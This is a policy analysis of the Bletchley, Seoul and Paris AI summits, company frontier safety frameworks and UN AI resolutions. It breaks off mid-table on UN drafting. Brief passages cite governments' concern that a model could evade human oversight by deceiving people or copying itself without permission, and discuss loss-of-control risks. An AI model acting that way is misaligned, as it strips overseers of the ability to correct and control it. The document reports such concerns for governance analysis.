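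This division of labour seemed reasonable. The Council of Europe, for instance, was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But China belonged to none of the four forums that Britain named, so Britain could not use them to raise surveillance or discrimination with Beijing, though China would probably not have attended a summit on surveillance. Leaving issues to domestic policy was harder to justify, because Sunak was in no hurry to regulate at home.

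The critics were right that the agenda had little room for present harms. It is less clear that the summit took anything away from work on those harms, since there is no sign that governments would otherwise have met to discuss hiring algorithms. Participants recorded in the Chair's Summary that addressing frontier risk did not rule out addressing existing harms, and many wanted to do both at once. However, the summit's practical results mostly concerned frontier risk.

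### Institutes, tests and a scientific report

A year later, Brookings judged the safety institutes to be the most concrete of these results. Britain made its taskforce permanent under the new name, and its immediate task was to prepare to test the next generation of models. South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had also set up institutes by the autumn of 2024. None of them was a regulator. Anthropic voluntarily gave the British institute access to a model, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, praised the institute for working as fast as a start-up, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The institute's remit also included bias and misinformation, which partly answered the critics.

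On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, backed a plan for testing. Under the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would make sure outside experts evaluated frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. Governments would share the results, where they safely could, with countries where companies planned to deploy the models. The plan was far more specific than anything in the declaration, although Axios described it as non-binding. No African or Latin American country backed it. Participants said they would look to support poorer countries' testing capabilities "as appropriate".

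All the countries present supported a third project, a report on the state of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The report was to summarise existing research on frontier models and make no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Sunak drew inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Carnegie Endowment, which advised the British government, had argued for an expert panel and for testing before release, and had helped to outline an institute.

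Britain also secured agreement for two more summits. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would host the first within six months and France the second about a year after Bletchley. Participants left their bolder ideas for those meetings, including turning voluntary commitments into law and presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Outside the declaration, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million development programme for responsible AI in Africa.

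### How much the signatories agreed on

On the summit's first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the signatories had reached a "shared understanding" of the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. The roundtable summaries published that day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) show less unity. The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk. It found it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human oversight, but said the evidence could not rule this out. It also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the attendees' statement, chaired the group on AI in society. Its summary called the risks of existing frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights" and equality.

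Another group, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that open release is irreversible, while China's vice-minister called for more open release at the same summit. These groups included academics and companies, so their summaries are poor evidence of national positions. But the Chair's Summary also records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised".

Entman's four functions of a frame help show what the signatories agreed on. They defined the problem as the risk that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. They attributed this risk partly to poor understanding of what the models can do, without blaming anyone for it. They came close to a moral judgement by assigning special responsibility to developers. As remedies, they proposed more research and whatever policies each country thought fit. The testing plan went further, but only ten of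 the 28 countries backed it. The other eighteen did not necessarily object, because Britain had kept the second day's meeting small and some may never have had the chance to back the plan.

The governments therefore shared the narrow view that catastrophic harm was possible and that they did not understand it well enough. This agreement had some value. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global AI risk, and support for Bengio's report is consistent with governments being sincerely unsure. Beyond that, they mostly agreed on wording, and had not settled how likely the harm was, whether it mattered more than discrimination or poverty, or who should have the power to stop a model's release.

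## Seoul, May 2024: safety, innovation and inclusivity side by side

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit six months after Bletchley. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The guest list was much the same as before. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* quotes Yoon's opening speech, in which he promised to "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". The leaders now called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", without ranking them.

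### Why South Korea wanted three aims

Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusivity as values for new digital norms, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). In his closing remarks he said the leaders agreed that AI's risks and opportunities must be balanced, Asia Business Daily reported. Sunak accepted this wider agenda, and had published a joint article with Yoon on the three themes before the summit, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

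South Korea also had an AI industry to promote. The participants' list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes Naver, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. A meeting solely about the dangers of frontier models, most of them American, would have had little to offer these companies. Ministers adopted a statement on the second day that encouraged developers to use "low-power AI chips", a very specific product for a diplomatic text. The passage reflected South Korea's vision for energy-efficient AI and semiconductors, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*. It is fairly safe to infer an industrial motive from this evidence.

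CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. But the extra topics diluted the speeches more than the promises. Brookings found that the governments said much less about next steps on innovation and inclusivity than on safety.

"Inclusivity" in Seoul also meant something weaker than it does in the inclusion frame. Ministers used the word mostly for education, capacity-building (helping countries acquire the means to use and govern AI) and sharing AI's benefits, which belong to the development frame. They encouraged developing countries to take part in discussions but offered them no share in decisions. The leaders who promised to include a wide range of voices came from ten rich countries and the EU.

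### Four texts

The summit produced three government texts and one company pledge.

| Text | Signatories | Most exact undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | To support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same leaders | To cooperate on safety science, possibly by sharing information on models and building tests together |
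| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | To identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for before Paris |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and to hold back any model that they cannot keep below them |

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is the vaguest of the four. Its nine paragraphs mostly express approval and support. Unlike at Bletchley, the leaders named the forums they wanted to work with, including the UN, the G7 and the G20, and welcomed a recent General Assembly resolution on AI.

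The Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration, laid the basis for a network of safety institutes. Its signatories wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible, so that one country could use another's tests. Under the Statement, the institutes "may" share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and incidents, and create evaluations together, but they are not required to. CSIS counted the planned network among the summit's substantive results. The American institute called a meeting of its counterparts in San Francisco for that November. Brookings warned that the network would do little for safety until its members agreed on risk thresholds and on how to test for them.

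The Ministerial Statement has more signatories but describes the danger more exactly. Its text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This wording is much harder to read as harmless than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control", and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all signed it. The statement's commitments are less firm, however, as ministers "recognize" their role in promoting outside evaluation and "plan to share" test data "as appropriate".

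Smaller groups wrote more exact texts at Bletchley, where the ten-country testing plan was more exact than the 28-country declaration, and Seoul partly repeated this pattern. The companies accepted a procedure and a deadline, while the 28 parties to the Ministerial Statement mostly announced intentions. The 11 parties to the Statement of Intent also listed more kinds of cooperation on the institutes than the ministers did. But the same 11 parties signed the Seoul Declaration, so the number of signatories cannot explain why it is so vague. Leaders tend to leave details to others. The companies also had an easier task, because each promised to write its own rules and did not have to accept a competitor's.

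### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the pledge in full. Its core is a sequence of steps for each company:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close each model is.
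3. Describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

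The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold, so it launched the model with stronger protection against theft and against users trying to get round its safeguards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anthropic had published the first version of this policy in September 2023, before Bletchley, so the Seoul pledge called for other companies to do what a competitor was already doing.

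The pledge leaves most of the power with the company, which picks the threshold, measures the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its home government gives input "as appropriate". Brookings considered the pledge less specific than companies' earlier promises to the White House, for example on watermarking and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). That judgement is a little harsh, because the companies reaffirmed red teaming and the labelling of AI-generated content in the preamble, though without much detail. Brookings did see the thresholds as new, and hoped they might lead to a harmonized global approach.

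### What became of the pledge

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more companies joined just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025 only 12 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed six that had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

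The frameworks that companies did publish are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so lack of knowledge explains only part of the gap.

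The results are worst on the most ambitious part of the Seoul pledge, which was that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Measures against loss of control were mostly still research plans. Several companies also judge their risk relative to what competitors have released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

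These scores measure only what companies wrote. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By then, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to outside reviews.

The Seoul pledge allows companies to change their approach if they explain why in public, but its strongest promise was to stop in the extreme case. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring framework, weakened its own version by dropping its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company gains little safety by stopping while its rivals continue.

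The pledge has had more influence through legislation. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show they comply with the law by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework in California. A vague framework presumably reduces a company's risk of a fine, which gives the company a reason to keep it vague.

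### China attended, and Zhipu signed

China is one of the 20 governments on the official participants' list. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that China took part in that day's discussions in person, but does not list it among the signatories of the Ministerial Statement. The other 19 governments on the participants' list all signed, as did eight that are not on it, such as Chile and Kenya.

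The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu as one of the 16 signatories and includes a supportive statement from Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang. Oddly, Zhipu is missing from the participants' list. Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, is on that list but did not sign.

CSIS reported that the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting, which is good evidence of why it did not sign the two leaders' texts. There is only conjecture about why it did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Brookings guessed that China did not sign the Declaration because it was reluctant to accept Western-centric rules, but admitted that the reason was not entirely clear. The same reluctance could have applied to the ministers' text. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues,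 2025) takes China's absence as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits, but does not give a motive.

Some circumstantial evidence supports Brookings. China had recently co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI in the General Assembly, so it was willing to endorse an American text in a forum where every state had a vote. Beijing may instead have disliked the passage on outside evaluation of models, since it had also stayed out of the Bletchley testing plan. Language about democracy is an unlikely reason. The leaders promised to protect "democratic values", but the ministers left that phrase out, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed. China did sign the declaration at the next summit, in Paris.

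Brookings' idea that Beijing used Zhipu as a trial balloon is also conjecture. MiniMax and 01.AI did later join the pledge, which fits the idea, but they may have had their own commercial reasons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises at home, signing commitments under a state-backed industry alliance to assess models for safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a model framework with "red lines" for cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control. The idea of thresholds has clearly reached China, but there is less public evidence that companies there apply them. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

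### The thresholds that governments were to share

Governments took on a task similar to the companies'. In the Ministerial Statement, they planned to work with industry and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British government announced this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", a firmer commitment than the one ministers had signed.

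It is unclear whether any joint proposal reached Paris. A few months before that summit, Brookings still listed agreement on thresholds among the things the institutes needed to achieve. The companies set their own thresholds in the frameworks they published, and at the end of 2025 companies were still defining intolerable risk for themselves. The French hosts had other priorities, and officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris.

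## Paris, February 2025: the United States and Britain decline to sign

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". The French used "action" mostly to mean getting AI into use, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, and President Macron wanted to sound optimistic. About 60 governments signed a joint statement at the end, but the United States and Britain, which had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, did not.

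### A larger summit with five themes

The organisers chose five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Public-interest AI roughly means shared data, models and computing power for purposes that companies may neglect. Frontier risk had filled most of the Bletchley agenda, but in Paris it was at most part of the "trust" theme.

France gathered more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with the roughly 100 Britain had invited to Bletchley Park. CSIS points out that the larger gathering made consensus harder but suited a host looking for investors. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

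### What the signatories agreed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six paragraphs, most of which use the development and inclusion frames. The signatories' first priority is to make AI accessible "to reduce digital divides". They also want to help developing countries build AI capacity and to prevent a few firms from dominating the market. Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and India, founded a platform to support public-interest projects with data, computing power and training. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, which had not yet begun work.

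The signatories want AI to be "human rights based" and call for a "global reflection" that includes human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection, but they don't promise to change any practice. They also plan a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

The passages on energy and the environment fit none of the five frames well, because the harm is neither to the state nor to particular people. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. France separately launched a coalition for sustainable AI with 91 partners, including ten countries and 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

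The signatories use the frontier safety frame mainly to praise the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. They "note" the voluntary commitments made there but do not mention the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by the Paris summit. The word "risk" occurs once, in a sentence about information integrity, which in practice mostly means misinformation. The word "safety" still appears in several places, but no sentence describes what might go wrong with a very capable model. CSIS's view that the concept of AI safety had disappeared from the official documents is therefore only slightly too strong. The security frame gets even less attention, because a footnote limits the whole Statement to civil uses of AI.

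Most of this wording was settled before the leaders arrived. All EU delegations had approved the Statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), so a major change would have meant asking 27 governments to approve it again. The draft in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated the next day, is nearly identical to the final text.

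A working group of 29 states, along with companies and civil society organisations, had spent seven months preparing a map of AI governance, according to its chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). In the draft, signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping" of the field. After a late change, they only take note of discussions in international forums. It is unclear who asked for the weaker wording.

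### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), but about AI opportunity. He made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
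- American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

Much of this used the security frame, with an economic argument added. Vance promised to keep the most powerful systems in the United States, on American chips, and to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities. He warned that buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but few listeners can have doubted that he meant it. Some Europeans later applied the same reasoning to dependence on American suppliers.

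Vance also argued that established companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors. Civil society groups had voiced a similar suspicion before Bletchley, but they wanted stricter laws, while Vance wanted fewer. His argument is a good reason to check who gains from a rule, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. It is also weaker against rules that apply only to frontier models, since those mainly constrain the largest developers.

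He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and its data protection law, the GDPR. He also mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. None of his examples of overreach concerned frontier models in particular. He called the subject "safety", but he mostly objected to measures that Europeans would defend under the rights frame. He acknowledged that safety concerns should not "go out the window".

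Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her speech. CSIS saw this as a sign of how far apart the two sides were, but found it odd because she too spoke about action and optimism. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of public money to bring planned European investment to €200 billion. Macron promoted French nuclear power as a source of energy for AI. The leaders disagreed about regulation and international institutions but agreed on building AI faster, and none came to Paris mainly to defend the Bletchley agenda.

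### What the United States objected to

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that it did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette wrote that it declined to explain. Vance did not mention the Statement in his speech, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of its reasons for refusing.

Press accounts fill some of the gap, mostly from unnamed sources. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off (Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of the report). The Times reported that Washington had pushed to remove wording about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about international frameworks, according to a copy on Storyfa. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris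 AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites another Times report that the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations.

If that last report is accurate, the drafters met one of the three conditions. The Statement does not mention existential risk, but it names the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the environment. France might have left existential risk out even without American pressure, since Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls speakers dismissing it as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

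The Statement's wording explains the American refusal better than fear of being bound, since signing would have imposed no legal duty. Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and was ending federal diversity programmes, and he had long been hostile to climate policy. The Statement had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. In the text, "diversity" refers to the AI ecosystem and "inclusive" mostly to countries and participants, but the administration's supporters would probably not have read past the title. Signing would have made the administration look aligned with its political opponents. Worldcrunch noted that this was the first international document drafted since Trump's return, which would have made an American signature more conspicuous.

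The United States may also have objected to the declaration's substance. The signatories backed a Global Dialogue and a scientific panel under the UN, and American officials later spoke against giving the UN such a role. Both explanations could be true, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered more. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reported that France responded to the refusals by playing down the declaration's value.

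### Britain's different reason

Britain did give a reason. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted a government spokesperson who "agreed with much of" the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental language was evidently not the obstacle.

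Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The Financial Times quoted a person close to the government who called the wording "too restrictive", nearly the opposite of the government's complaint that it was unclear. The obvious suspicion was that Britain did not want to break with Washington, but the prime minister's spokesman denied it, saying "This is not about the U.S.", according to Newsday.

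Britain's objection is a little strange by its own earlier standards. The Bletchley Declaration contained no more practical detail on governance than the Paris Statement, and Britain had kept military AI largely off the agenda in 2023. But a different party was now in power, and it could reasonably have wanted more from a third summit than from a first. The Bletchley text had also at least named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. Britain's stated reason is therefore credible, but it may not be the only one.

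The Americans apparently disliked the text's contents, while the British said it left too much out. It would have been hard to satisfy both with one amendment, because more detail on global governance might have pleased the British but would have given the Americans more to object to.

### Who signed, and why China and India could

The number of signatories depends on the date and on what is counted. The French presidency's list of 11 February shows 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so the correct figure was 57. The Canadian Prime Minister's list, which CNW (2025) distributed on 12 February, adds Cambodia, making 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gave 61 countries, but CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", which suggests that the higher figure includes organisations.

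Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are also missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, though a government may be missing from the list for reasons other than refusal.

India had strong reasons to sign the Statement. It had helped write the agenda. It co-chaired the summit, an Indian and a French official led the governance working group, and India was a founder of the public-interest platform. It also expected to host the next summit, and the Statement's emphasis on open models, access and capacity-building matched what Prime Minister Modi was asking for.

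The text also suited China in other ways. Signatories support open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government free to apply its own rules. They endorse a role for the UN, as China had done in its Global AI Governance Initiative. They list the 2025 World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai, among the coming milestones. The text doesn't mention outsiders testing a country's models, which fits the guess that such a passage had kept China from signing in Seoul.

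China had already accepted similar words on human rights at Bletchley. Xinhua's report on the Statement, which China Daily carried as *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), included the phrase "human rights based". Once the United States had refused, signing also let China look more cooperative than the United States without giving anything up.

### Critics and defenders

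The summit dismayed people who worried about frontier risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Civil society groups had also called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", but because they thought it focused too much on frontier risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who gives the most detailed account, reports that companies presented their safety frameworks off site, at events participants had hastily organised in Paris hotels. The organisers gave a back room to the first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. CSIS adds that companies used the main stage to show new products, although many had by then published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

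Others thought the change of subject was overdue. In *Expert Comment*, written at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the declaration a "welcome shift away" from the earlier focus on AI safety, though they thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance. Civil society groups had made much the same case against the Bletchley agenda. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* credited the organisers with bringing poorer countries into the discussions.

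This is a fair complaint about the earlier agenda but a weaker defence of Paris, because other concerns gained little from the reduced attention to frontier risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too. New America wanted future declarations to deal with poorer countries' problems in more detail, and CSIS found few concrete actions. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. The wider agenda did produce the public-interest platform, which a summit limited to frontier risk would be unlikely to have produced.

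### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Britain remained concerned about losing control of advanced AI after renaming its institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that such a loss of control "would be catastrophic". Under either name, an institute can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The Americans chose the word "innovation", which was closer to Vance's speech, though their institute's new name also referred to standards for testing models.

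The word "safety" had probably become a political problem in Washington because it covered too many things. In 2023 Kamala Harris had deliberately broadened it to include harms to individuals. By 2025, the Financial Times reported, Elon Musk and others around Trump were attacking "woke" concerns over AI safety, by which they meant bias and misinformation. "Security" had fewer of these associations. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Americans would more easily accept separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, since such talks would not require broad regulation across society. But "security" would hardly cover some harms that Harris's use of "safety" included, such as a biased algorithm refusing someone a loan.

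## The United Nations, 2023 to 2025: development resolutions and security debates

While Britain, South Korea and France hosted AI summits, governments were also negotiating about AI at the UN, where no host country decided who could take part. In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Member states agreed much less about weapons and about who should govern the technology.

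### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March. China's resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July. In both, members begin by resolving to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", but the texts differ after that.

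| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unreliable information, accidents, malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", with no list |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights and should counteract algorithmic bias |
| Safeguards | Testing before deployment, incident reporting, labels on AI content, human oversight | Nothing specific |
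| Help for poorer countries | Finance, technical assistance, technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Much the same, plus joint laboratories, training centres and a report by the secretary-general |
| Business environment | States recognise a need to collaborate on making it fair and non-discriminatory | States call on the international community to provide one |

The American-led text mostly combines the rights frame with the development frame. In its strongest sentence, members call on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. The government texts from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris contain no request that states stop doing anything. But each government judges for itself whether its systems break the law, so China gave up little by accepting this sentence, as with the human rights language at Bletchley.

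The frontier safety frame is much weaker in the resolution. The American representative spoke of many existential challenges when introducing it, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. But the text has no passage on loss of control, and it comes closest to extreme risk in a phrase about "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". Its safeguards, such as testing before release, resemble those a frontier safety official would ask for, but they cover AI systems in general, and states need only encourage them "where appropriate".

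China's text, resolution 78/311, relies on the development frame, with some of the inclusion frame. It also reuses agreed language, meaning wording from an earlier accepted text that nobody needs to negotiate again. It repeats the American-led resolution's sentence about "improper or malicious" design and use of AI almost word for word, but leaves out the list of harms that follows. It also repeats the definition of trustworthy AI, but leaves out "privacy preserving".

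By contrast, the passage on business became more prominent between March and July. The words "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" moved from deep inside a paragraph about the private sector to the core of their own paragraph, with a stronger verb. An official in Beijing would read this as a complaint about American controls on chip exports, while one in Washington could read it as a demand that China treat foreign companies fairly. Members also noted "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development. That was probably aimed at sanctions too, but the United States could accept it because it considers its own export controls lawful.

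China did not get everything it had asked for in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative claimed equal rights to develop AI, while the resolution offers "equal opportunities" and immediately adds respect for intellectual property. Members supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but only in international development cooperation. The UN already had that role, which gives it no new authority over AI.

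### Why nobody asked for a vote

Both resolutions had wide support. The United States introduced its draft with 54 other sponsors, and more than 120 states had backed it by the time it was adopted, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the Chinese text after four rounds of consultations, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

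Each sponsor included framings other than its own. The United States put sustainable development in its resolution's title and included a long paragraph on assistance for developing countries, which make up most of the General Assembly. China accepted several references to human rights in its resolution. Both resolutions supported helping poor countries use AI, so a government that opposed either one would have had to justify opposing that help.

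States also gave up very little by agreeing. Neither resolution was binding, and the drafters hedged even the recommendations. Technology transfer happens "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that doesn't want to share its technology can decline. The low stakes are probably the better explanation of the two, since the same states later disagreed openly about texts that concerned their armed forces.

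Both resolutions excluded those forces. Resolution 78/265 defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to cover only systems "in the non-military domain", and 78/311 states that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This allowed the United States to endorse testing and China to endorse explainable, human-centred systems without either having to consider the implications for targeting software or intelligence work. It also removed most of the security framing from the discussion, and security was the subject on which the two governments trusted each other least.

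The resolutions exclude military AI, but many AI systems have both civil and military uses. A model that finds faults in software can help a bank or an army's hackers, and a state can take a system outside the resolutions by describing it as military.

### The 118 states outside the other initiatives

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the body examined which states had taken part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the OECD's AI principles and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Only the seven G7 members had taken part in all of them. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had taken part in none, most of them developing countries.

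This is the best single number in support of the inclusion frame, and it gave the UN a claim to be the natural place for AI governance. However, it measures attendance, which is a poor guide to influence. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are not among the 118 because Britain invited them to Bletchley Park, yet none of the three backed the testing plan there. A state could also be among the 118 because it had no interest in the subject. A seat in the General Assembly would not give any of these states control over the mostly American and Chinese companies that build the models.

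The advisory body recommended measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI capacity. It did not recommend an international agency with inspection powers, but left open the option of creating one later.

### The Global Digital Compact

Member states took up parts of this advice on 22 September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. They decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on its governance. Instead of creating the fund, they asked the secretary-general for options for voluntary financing. Guterres had reported on these options by September 2025.

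The Compact left open who would choose the scientists and what the dialogue should produce. The president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead negotiations on both questions, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The talks took about eight months and led to Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025.

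### What changed between the drafts

The successive drafts show what governments gave up. The clearest change was to the formal result that states would negotiate after the first dialogues.

| Text | Planned result on AI governance |
|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
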